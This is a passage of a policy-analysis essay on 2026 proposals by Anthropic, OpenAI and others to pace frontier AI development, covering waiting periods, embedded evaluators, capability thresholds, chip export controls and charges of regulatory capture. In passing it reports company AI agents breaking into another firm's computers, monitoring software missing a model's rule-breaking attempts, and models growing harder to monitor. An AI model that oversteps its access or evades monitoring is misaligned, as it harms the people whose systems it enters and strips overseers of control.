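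Anthropic described its summer pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. It had halted cybersecurity evaluations run with outside parties and, for several weeks, stopped using the riskier simulated settings in which its models practise tasks. It continued to release products, including Claude Fable 5.1 the day after publication.

These pauses show that a leading developer can stop important work for weeks without losing its place in the market. Executives who say that no company can slow down alone now have to explain why a company can pause for weeks but not for months. The pauses are weaker evidence that executives fear catastrophe. A company whose agents have just broken into somebody else's computers has to worry about lawsuits, customers and regulators, and its leaders would probably stop to fix the problem even if they dismissed the risk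 of extinction.

### Amodei's September essay

The July letter *Pacing the Frontier* showed that many employees wanted the means to slow down. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning about the threat to humanity. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by late November many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Employees who say this publicly risk more than an executive who agrees with them, but they don't have to answer to investors for the result.

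Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, days after Coxon resigned. Amodei wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that prevention could keep up. One of his reasons was that AI progress had been accelerating since the summer.

His plan began with outside evaluators working inside each frontier company. ABC News reported that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, they could investigate incidents, examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product, and publish their findings, subject to limited confidentiality and security restrictions.

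The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Governments might have to convene the talks and grant narrow exemptions from antitrust law. Amodei preferred checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a set level of capability, its developer would need evidence of particular safety properties before developing it further or releasing it.

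The third step was an agreement with China and other authoritarian governments. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible part. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and limiting how fast AI systems improve themselves would be harder still. He compared the idea to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other.

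Only the first step committed Anthropic to anything immediately. The second and third depended on other companies and governments, and Amodei had not yet proposed a specific waiting period or said what a regulator should be able to block.

### The replies and the White House accord

Altman agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier". He called the plan for embedded evaluators a "great idea", said OpenAI would adopt it too, and welcomed a federal framework of safety standards. Musk and Hassabis also supported the direction, but of the rival chief executives who replied, only Altman promised a specific change at his own company.

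Zuckerberg disagreed that the industry needed to coordinate. He pointed out that Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The example supports his claim that a company can act responsibly without a rule, but the reason for having a rule is that not every company may do so, and the example does not show that every company will.

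On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and none of its measures slows development by itself, so Zuckerberg could sign it without contradicting himself. Mistral did not sign.

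Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company breaking its voluntary promises would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). That is the main argument for moving from promises to law, and Anthropic had given an example of the problem in February when it withdrew its own pause pledge. VandeHei and Allen noted in early December that no new laws or real enforcement had followed in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

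### Amodei's five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei published the second part of his essay, which he called an early outline for legislation. His position on enforcement was now much clearer. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, as VandeHei and Allen quote him. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes his five principles in detail:

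1. Companies would assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, as well as before selling it. They would have to report serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. A regulator could block the release of a model that was too dangerous.
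3. The embedded evaluators of his September plan would become a legal requirement. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement.
5. The law would hold back the most capable models until safety measures had caught up.

Amodei considered two ways to apply the fifth principle. The law could limit the computing power companies use to make models more capable, or it could bar them from training or using a model above a certain capability level without matching safeguards. He preferred the second and wanted a regulator to set the thresholds.

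Suppose a developer's next model crosses a threshold for hacking ability, and in tests the developer's monitoring software misses a third (an invented figure) of the model's attempts to break the rules. Under the fifth principle, an agency could forbid further training until the monitoring improved. SB 1047 as passed would not have allowed this, because it restricted only a model's use and release. A pause under the fifth principle would also bind a company that disagreed with it, unlike any step OpenAI or Anthropic had taken since July.

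This differed substantially from Anthropic's leaked October draft, which would not have let a regulator set such standards or halt a model without a judge. Criticism of the draft may have persuaded him, or he may always have wanted more than he thought Congress would pass. A five-point outline is also easier to write than a bill because it can leave out the clauses on evidence and appeals, where the October draft was weakest.

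thezvi supported most of the principles but doubted that they would constrain a company that wanted to evade them. thezvi could not see how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find difficult to game, and thought Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could do the same if they chose. The objection is less serious for the fifth principle, provided that a regulator can measure the safeguards itself.

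*Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an account of the backlash on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, reports the opposite objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He objected that Amodei spent pages on making AI trustworthy and none on the officials who would control it. Anthropic had good reason to take that seriously after the Commerce Department's June order, but Amodei still asked for a stronger regulator.

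### What a waiting period would do

Amodei proposed requiring developers to wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to improve later ones. The responsible agency could extend the wait considerably, and narrow exceptions would allow safety work to continue. He compared the mechanism to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

The effect of a wait depends on how long a company takes to produce each new model. If a generation takes T days and the law adds a wait of W days, each generation takes up to (T + W) / T times as long. The table applies this formula to invented generation times and assumes that the company can do nothing useful toward the next model during the wait.

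| Time to build each generation | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 1.08 times as long | 1.33 times | 1.5 times |
| 60 days | 1.23 times | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| 30 days | 1.47 times | 3 times | 4 times |

A fixed wait is a mild burden while people do most of the work and each generation of models takes half a year, but it becomes a severe one if AI systems begin to build their successors every month. That is also when Amodei most wants people to have time to study each model. Freedom Bunker quotes him calling full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He thought AI could not yet do it but might soon.

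The real effect would be smaller than the table suggests, because engineers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. The rule also depends on deciding when a new model is "significantly" more powerful. A company could avoid the wait by releasing a series of small improvements, unless the regulator compared each one with the last model that had completed a wait.

### What Anthropic imposed on itself

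Anthropic adopted a shorter version. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research to make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei presented the wait as an experiment and suggested it might become longer.

The company also postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei wrote that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. He also wrote that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

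Anthropic used the time to reassign staff and improve security. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others were due to follow. The company had begun training sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, which makes their weights harder to steal, and had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News.

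Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged in a note to the essay that this would recover some, but far from all, of the lost time. VandeHei and Allen reported that Anthropic had also pushed back its schedule for releasing frontier models. According to Freedom Bunker, new general releases would wait until the company was better at detecting misuse.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay removes up to half of it. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count, so at least one strong rival was not slowing down.

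If Anthropic believed that waiting 60 to 90 days was necessary for safety whatever its rivals did, it should already have adopted that wait instead of 14 days. Amodei's conduct is consistent with being willing to wait that long only if everyone else did. In the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to pause, a fearful company would behave this way, but so would one that expected the law never to pass.

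### Altman and Brockman's limits on superintelligence

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's essay. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system, one that reliably tried to do what people wanted, might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They therefore wanted to limit how far AI could surpass people, with society able to relax the limit as safety methods and human abilities improved.

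In a personal post that day, Altman wrote that the immediate constraints on progress would be alignment and "monitorability", meaning people's ability to see what a model is doing. After that, he wrote, society would have to decide how much smarter than people it was comfortable with AI becoming. NDTV Profit quotes him as adding that this was "not a natural position" for him to be excited about.

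Developers would have to demonstrate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first safeguard would concern monitoring, because OpenAI had found that its models became harder to monitor as they became more capable. The idea built on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on the monitoring improvements they would need before each threshold, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

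A threshold needs a measure, and OpenAI favoured perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average surprise at each piece of a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of pieces, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Better prediction gives a lower perplexity.

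Perplexity depends on how a company divides the text. If one developer counts whole words and its model gives each correct word a one-in-four chance, the perplexity is 4. If another developer splits each word into two halves and its model gives each correct half a one-in-two chance, the perplexity is 2, although the two models predict the text equally well. Pachocki accepted that results are difficult to compare between companies and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its model much more capable by letting it reason for longer. The published figures come from OpenAI's internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

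Publishing them still gives rivals some commercially useful information. But a company can do that without accepting any limit on its own progress.

### Who would enforce the limits

The two essays share the aim of holding back more capable models until safeguards are ready, but differ on who could make a company comply.

| Question | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds? | A regulator | Developers, through shared standards, with society deciding how far AI should surpass people |
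| Who checks the safeguards? | Government agencies or licensed outsiders, plus evaluators inside the company | Developers demonstrate them, but to whom is left open |
| What if a company refuses? | A regulator could block training or release | Left open |
| What is the role of Congress? | To pass a law that sets a minimum and leaves states free to go further in most areas | Left open |

By the report's definitions, Amodei proposed a pause obligation and blocking authority, while Altman and Brockman proposed a standard that someone else could make binding. They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. OpenAI would presumably judge whether its own system surrendered that control, so it would be difficult to prove that the company had broken the commitment.

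OpenAI's silence about enforcement does not show that the company opposes it, since OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules in September. But its November proposal did not withdraw its June position against letting the federal testing body block releases, so the government would still have no clear power to stop a developer that crossed a threshold without adequate monitoring.

Common standards would also remove the disadvantage that careful companies face, which OpenAI said it experienced during its September pause. This gives OpenAI a reason to want an enforcer, because careful companies would still be at a disadvantage if careless rivals could ignore the standards.

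VandeHei and Allen reported that Hassabis instead endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. He looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right", they wrote. He didn't say what would happen to a company that broke the pact. Google had made no pause comparable to Anthropic's.

### A share listing and an election

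Anthropic went public on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's essay, and raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history. It now had outside shareholders who could sell if a delay worried them, which should have made restraint harder.

Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10% on the day the essay came out, after falling the previous week, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. Investors may have decided that Anthropic could afford the delay or would benefit from safety rules. They may also have been reacting to its disclosure that day that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. Or the shares may have recovered after a bad week, as many do. Whatever the reason, the slowdown did not visibly hurt the share price.

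Democrats also won sweeping victories in the midterm elections in early November, and The Business Times judged that these results and growing public concern made AI safety legislation more likely. Although Trump could still veto a bill, an executive who asked for a mandatory slowdown in late November had a better chance of getting one than in September, when the president had just dismissed the idea of guardrails. Amodei's second essay is therefore better evidence than his first of what he would accept.

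The election also gave companies a reason to speak even if they did not want strict rules, because once a law looks likely, they can either help shape it or let others do so. Amodei's proposals were stricter than that purpose required, since OpenAI took part in the same debate without saying who should enforce the rules.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams. Casar responded to Amodei's essay on the evening it appeared, saying, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." The ban goes further than the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, which called for a prohibition that could end once scientists and the public were satisfied.

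No frontier company is known to have taken a public position on the bill. Amodei came closest when he wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits would be great, and that he believed people could build it safely. He seems to reject a permanent ban, but his statement doesn't quite address the bill, because Congress could ban superintelligence and still allow companies to develop weaker systems.

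thezvi wanted him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant developer. The answer would show which of the three reasons matters most. If Amodei mainly fears that China would continue alone, a verified worldwide pause should satisfy him. If he thinks that people can build superintelligence safely and that its benefits are worth having, he would oppose the pause anyway, and competition with China is not really what stands in the way.

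OpenAI's stated position is closer to Casar's. He wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, and OpenAI says it would rather never build such a system. His bill would turn that preference into a duty. However, Altman and Brockman wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and their limits, unlike Casar's, would loosen over time.

The companies' silence is weak evidence by itself, since few firms comment on every bill that is unlikely to pass soon. It would be stronger evidence if the bill reached a committee vote and OpenAI still declined to say whether it supported banning something it had promised not to build.

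### When a pause is a costly signal

A company that pauses gives up time, but it may give up less than the announced delay. Its net loss is that delay minus the time it would have lost anyway and the time it recovers later. Suppose a developer announces a six-week delay, but its new computers would have been two weeks late anyway, and small experiments during the wait save two weeks afterwards. The developer loses two weeks overall. If it has a 12-week lead over its rivals, that is a sixth of the lead, rather than the half implied by the announcement. Anthropic acknowledged recovering some time, but outsiders do not know how much, or whether it would have been ready to start in November.

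The pause also has to be one that an unworried executive would be unlikely to accept. OpenAI's August and September pauses fail this test fairly clearly, because any competent manager might have ordered them after such incidents. Anthropic's November delay does better. By the company's own account, nothing had gone wrong, rivals were still releasing models, and it had new shareholders to satisfy. But protecting weights from theft also protects a company's most valuable property, and a better-aligned model is easier to sell. An executive who cared only about profit might have accepted a six-week delay for those reasons.

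Anthropic could make its next pause more convincing in several ways. It could say in advance what it would have to achieve before resuming, so that outsiders could tell whether it had resumed early. It could let its embedded evaluators confirm what had stopped, including the smaller experiments. It could continue the pause after a rival overtook it, although its current policy promises no delay in that situation. It could also let someone else decide when to restart. Anthropic has promised to extend its delay if it is dissatisfied in January, but that leaves the decision with Anthropic. A contract requiring the evaluators' agreement would give up this control, which Amodei is asking Congress to take away from every frontier developer.

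## Support for rules that fall on competitors

A company that pauses bears the burden itself, but AI executives also support some rules that would mainly burden others. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei backed three bills to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Anthropic does not sell chips, so the bills would place no duties on it. An executive might support such rules out of fear of a catastrophe or only to weaken rivals.

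### Chip export controls

Members of Congress want to attach the three bills to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December the last committee chairman whose approval they needed had agreed, although Congress still had to pass the package.

| Bill | What it would do | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
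| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales to China of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell, and limit Chinese firms' remote use of such chips abroad | Nvidia and Chinese AI developers |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track exported chips, so that smugglers cannot divert them | Chipmakers and their overseas customers |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and extend US controls abroad if they do not | ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan and Chinese chipmakers |

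Eastland describes the AI Overwatch Act's ban as lasting at least 18 months, while Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe it as permanent.

The controls fit Amodei's argument for slowing down, because American companies can slow down only while they are ahead, and Chinese developers need advanced chips to catch up. Lawfare estimated that the federal rule allowing sales of Nvidia's older H200 chip could give China the equivalent of nearly 900,000 of them, about twice what Chinese factories are expected to produce in 2026.

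Amodei's company would also gain commercially. In November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of large overseas data centres. Losing all access to them could lengthen the gap between the Chinese developer Moonshot's major releases from about six months to more than a year, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). American developers might also get more chips. Gregory Allen of CSIS argued in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* that any chips Nvidia sold to China would otherwise have gone to buyers elsewhere, especially in the United States.

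Nvidia disputes that there is a shortage. In 2025 it led the lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first refusal on advanced chips. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* also opposed the bill, arguing that it would hurt American chipmakers without improving security. Nvidia has as clear an interest in the matter as Anthropic does. Eastland reports that even with its best chips barred from China, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from sales to the region in the three months to October 2026.

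OpenAI's public support for export controls on China has shifted with the politics. In March 2025 it told the Trump administration that it supported "strict export controls" on China. By October 2026 it had gone quiet on the issue, according to a Politico report relayed in *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia had meanwhile invested $30 billion in OpenAI and agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a data centre that OpenAI will lease. A lobbyist gave a different reason for the silence, saying that nobody wanted to challenge the president, who is close to Nvidia.

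On 12 November Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had privately told lawmakers it supported all three bills. By then Democrats had won both houses of Congress. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that day over a scandal that had turned many lawmakers against the company, though its board reinstated him 11 days later. According to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*, OpenAI says that a lead in chips gives American developers room to pace their work. It had been considering the measures for months, but its support became known once the bills were popular, and it had said little while support was risky.

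Anthropic gave up a little more to support the bills. It backed them while the president was still defending Nvidia's sales, and in September it quit a major technology trade group that was trying to soften the bills, Stan reports.

### Chinese and open-weight models

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled American ones on some benchmarks and cost customers far less. The Trump administration began to consider restrictions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and more than 20 other companies published a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models (quoted in Su, 2026, *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). The signatories had interests of their own, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Microsoft sells access to open models and Meta has built much of its AI strategy on publishing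 weights.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later. Yet the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. If that is right, OpenAI's two positions conflict unless it wanted only narrow restrictions on particular Chinese models. Mint's *Top American AI execs sound alarm on Chinese models* reported that OpenAI executive Dean Ball publicly called a world dominated by open-weight models a "dystopian hellscape". It also reported that he later said he was not asking the government to discourage Chinese AI, and that OpenAI said he was not speaking for the company.

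Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open-weight models, and wanted mandatory safety tests before release for both open and closed models (*Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026). Days earlier, nearly 200 start-ups had warned that a ban on Chinese open models would hand the market to Anthropic (Constantin, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*, 2026).

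Identical tests would still burden open-weight developers more. Anthropic's June framework would count a model's safeguards in its favour, but users can remove an open model's refusals, a practice known as "abliteration". If two models could give equally good help with growing a pathogen, the closed one might pass and the open one fail. The open model would be more dangerous, but the tests would also give an advantage to companies that keep their weights private.

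The framework's provisions on distillation look more like commercial protection. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The framework would have large developers monitor for unauthorized attempts and set up channels for reporting them to the government and to one another. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, of distillation without permission. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's gains.

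### Whom the thresholds bind

The June framework's thresholds (10²⁵ calculations, plus either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending a year) would almost certainly cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Mistral and Moonshot would be covered only if they met the revenue or spending threshold. An American agency might also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no business in the United States. A bank that spends $2 billion on AI but trains no large models would be exempt.

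A start-up that built a dangerous model cheaply would also be exempt. Anthropic acknowledged that dangerous models may need less computing power in future and suggested adding a threshold based on capability. A regulator would review the criteria every year, so the exemption might not last.

Much of the cost of complying is fixed. A company needs outside evaluators, a security programme and staff to write reports whether it has a million customers or a hundred million. The table assumes that all this costs $50 million a year for each of four hypothetical companies that train models above the computing threshold.

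| Company | AI revenue | AI research spending | Covered? | Compliance cost as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $100 million | $300 million | No | 0% |
| Growing firm | $600 million | $900 million | Yes | 8.3% |
| Well-funded newcomer | $200 million | $2 billion | Yes | 25% |
| Market leader | $60 billion | $20 billion | Yes | 0.08% |

The exemption helps the start-up a great deal, since without the thresholds it would pay half its revenue. Among the covered companies, however, the fixed cost favours the largest. The newcomer's investors could probably bear it, since it adds only 2.5% to the research budget, but the growing firm has less room. A company earning $490 million might also avoid growing, because if it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it would need another $250 million in sales to pay for compliance. Anthropic proposed fines that rise with worldwide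 revenue. These would offset some of the leader's advantage, but only companies that break the rules would pay them.

### The accusation of capture

David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He now co-chairs the president's science and technology council. His argument, with additions from two conservative outlets, rests on five premises:

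1. Anthropic exaggerates the danger. Sacks said in May 2025 that loss of control was a legitimate worry but "hyped up to a level that there's simply no evidence for". The break-in at Hugging Face has since supplied some evidence, though not of a catastrophe.
2. Large companies can absorb the costs of regulation and small ones cannot. Sacks repeated this after Amodei's November essay, adding that the rules would not work for "the long tail of small custom models", as VandeHei and Allen reported. Zuckerberg had conceded the general point in 2018, when he said that a larger company like his "inherently just has the resources" to comply, according to Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026).
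3. Government testing would delay newcomers. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that China would win as a result. But a queue would delay Anthropic's models too.
4. The evaluators would be friendly to Anthropic. Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as the kind of group that should work inside the labs. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The ties do not prove leniency, but they would worry a rival whose model METR was judging.
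5. The leading companies want permission to collude. Amodei proposed that the government mediate talks on pacing for antitrust reasons, and Sacks told him to stop pretending that forming "a cartel" required suspending the law. But a statute that bound every frontier developer would not need an exemption.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that Meta has the most to lose, because its open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. The four-month figure seems to be Mozilla's September estimate for open-weight models in general, many of them Chinese, so it is weak evidence of how close Meta is. The column also criticizes Amodei's September essay for leaving out product liability, which grows with a company's sales while the cost of an audit does not. That criticism is fair to the essay, but not to Anthropic's wider position on liability.

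Even if all five premises were true, they would show only that Anthropic stood to benefit from the rules, not that it wanted them for that reason. The same inference would imply that Sacks, who invests in technology companies, opposes regulating them out of self-interest. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that in January he also opposed the chip export bill that became the AI Overwatch Act. Nvidia stood to gain from looser controls at the time.

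### Conviction and interest together

Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, told Tom's Hardware (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) that many of the companies' views on safety "are very genuinely held". He also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable because cheaper models threaten their advantage, and that governments should not let them form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke of King's College London likewise attributed the calls for pacing to both safety concerns and commercial anxiety, and found their timing suspicious.

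This is more plausible than Sacks's version because it does not require executives to have invented their fears, and Amodei was already working on these risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed. This version is also harder to refute, since mixed motives are consistent with almost anything a company does. Von Thun concludes that someone else should write the rules if the companies have an interest in them, and that conclusion does not depend on whether their fears are real.

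Amodei's defenders have three main replies to the charge of capture. One is that the thresholds exempt small firms. This answers most of the complaint about start-ups but leaves the growing firm in the table at a disadvantage. VandeHei and Allen note another drawback of the exemption, which is that safety advocates worry about small models too.

Another reply is that the proposals also bind the people who make them. Anthropic would face the same tests, audits and fines as OpenAI. But the same duties can burden some companies more than others. SB 1047, for example, would have burdened developers without safety plans more than Anthropic.

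In a third argument, relayed by UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok says that capture usually takes years and happens mostly behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are largely wary of the industry. This is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic could dictate a law, but it is less reassuring about what happens after a law passes. Townhall's example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new trunk airline. An AI regulator could likewise begin under public scrutiny and drift towards the companies it supervises once attention moved on. The debate has not been entirely public either, since Anthropic circulated its October draft bill privately.

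### A test for capture

Regulatory capture is a poor explanation for a company's support of a rule that binds the company as tightly as its rivals and burdens it more. Export controls don't bind Anthropic, so its support for them is weak evidence of fear, though it doesn't prove capture either. OpenAI's support is slightly stronger evidence, because the export-control bills would hurt one of its major shareholders.

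Mandatory testing of open and closed models binds Anthropic but probably burdens Meta more. Amodei's proposed waiting period could help or hurt the leading developer. If every developer had to wait after each new model, the leader would keep its lead. If only a model that advanced the frontier triggered the wait, a company 90 days ahead would lose 60 days of that lead while its rivals kept working.

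Keeping developers fully open to lawsuits is the clearest example of a rule that burdens a leading developer far more than a start-up, because a company's exposure grows with the number of people who use its models. An incumbent that wanted the law to protect its position would have had good reason to ask for the immunity that OpenAI briefly backed in Illinois. Anthropic opposed that immunity.

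## The reasons executives give, checked against later conduct

Most of the reasons AI companies gave for opposing binding rules between 2023 and 2026 imply how they would act later. For example, a company that says only Congress should regulate AI ought to support a bill in Congress that does so. If it never does, the stated reason probably wasn't the one that mattered most, though a company that does support such a bill may still have had other motives.

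### The rules are premature

In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that AI at about that year's level of capability should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens". The argument has merit, because legislators who write rules early have to guess which dangers will matter, and a wrong guess diverts engineers from the ones that do. But a company that makes this argument should become more willing to accept rules as its models become more capable.

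OpenAI has supported binding rules, though not consistently. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Two months later it testified for the Illinois bill that would have shielded it from liability for some mass harms. In August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it asked California to make developers monitor models for such break-ins during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

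By the reasoning in the 2025 post, there would also almost never be a good time to pass an ordinary law. OpenAI expected existing policy to mostly suffice if AI spread like earlier technologies, and had little faith in ordinary regulation if it did not.

### Congress should act, not the states

In his 2024 letter against SB 1047, OpenAI's Jason Kwon compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which the federal government mainly regulates. He would leave subjects such as biased hiring and deepfakes to the states. A year later Lehane told Governor Newsom that federal testers can use sensitive information and national security expertise that a state lacks. That is a good reason to have federal officials test models for biological weapons knowledge, but it gives little reason to stop a state from making a company publish a safety plan, which requires no sensitive information.

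If this was OpenAI's main objection, it should have backed a federal bill with real duties. It backed none in 2024, and in 2025 it asked the White House for a voluntary scheme. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI was the most supportive company in talks on a Senate Commerce Committee bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), published the same day, cites a Reuters report that the negotiators wanted a duty of care, a power to block unsafe models, and preemption of state laws.

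Supporting that draft would be a real concession from a company whose June blueprint denied federal testers any power to block a release. But Gold and Wu report that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself. Supporting negotiations also commits a company to less than endorsing a text does. Lehane had written a few days earlier that Congress should not "let the perfect become the enemy of the good", but he named no bill.

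Anthropic's record is also uneven. In June 2026 it wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Its October draft would have overridden state laws on frontier safety, yet Charlie Bullock, who otherwise praised the draft, considered it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act already before the House. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied in a statement reproduced by thezvi that the company had said since 2024 that only a very strong federal standard could justify an override. By that standard the draft was a mistake, and the company promised to revise it.

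### A patchwork of state laws is unworkable

Google complained to the White House in 2025 of a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, gave a concrete example at a panel in December 2026. He described online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect to do so, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). A company caught between those duties has a legitimate complaint. But the example concerns child safety, and a frontier developer can usually satisfy several states' AI safety laws by following the strictest.

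The group also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it, or 94%, is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate is therefore mostly a forecast of economic growth and includes little about the cost of complying with fifty sets of rules.

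Schruers told the panel that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective", which implies that his members would accept one strict national rule. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections in federal law, which would give companies a common standard without weakening protections. But in 2025 Meta supported a ten-year ban on state rules with nothing to replace them.

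The next test is a rewritten FRONTIER Act that would leave stricter state laws in force. Representative Trahan published a summary of it on 19 November, but her Republican co-author had not accepted the changes by 1 December, Lau and colleagues reported. A company that says it wants uniform rules could consistently oppose this version, because a federal minimum would still let state laws differ, but opposing Butler's idea would be harder to explain.

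### China will win

Lehane wrote to Newsom that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would gain from rules that burdened their American competitors. He compared the contest to the Space Race. The serious version of this worry is that American developers can be careful only while they are ahead.

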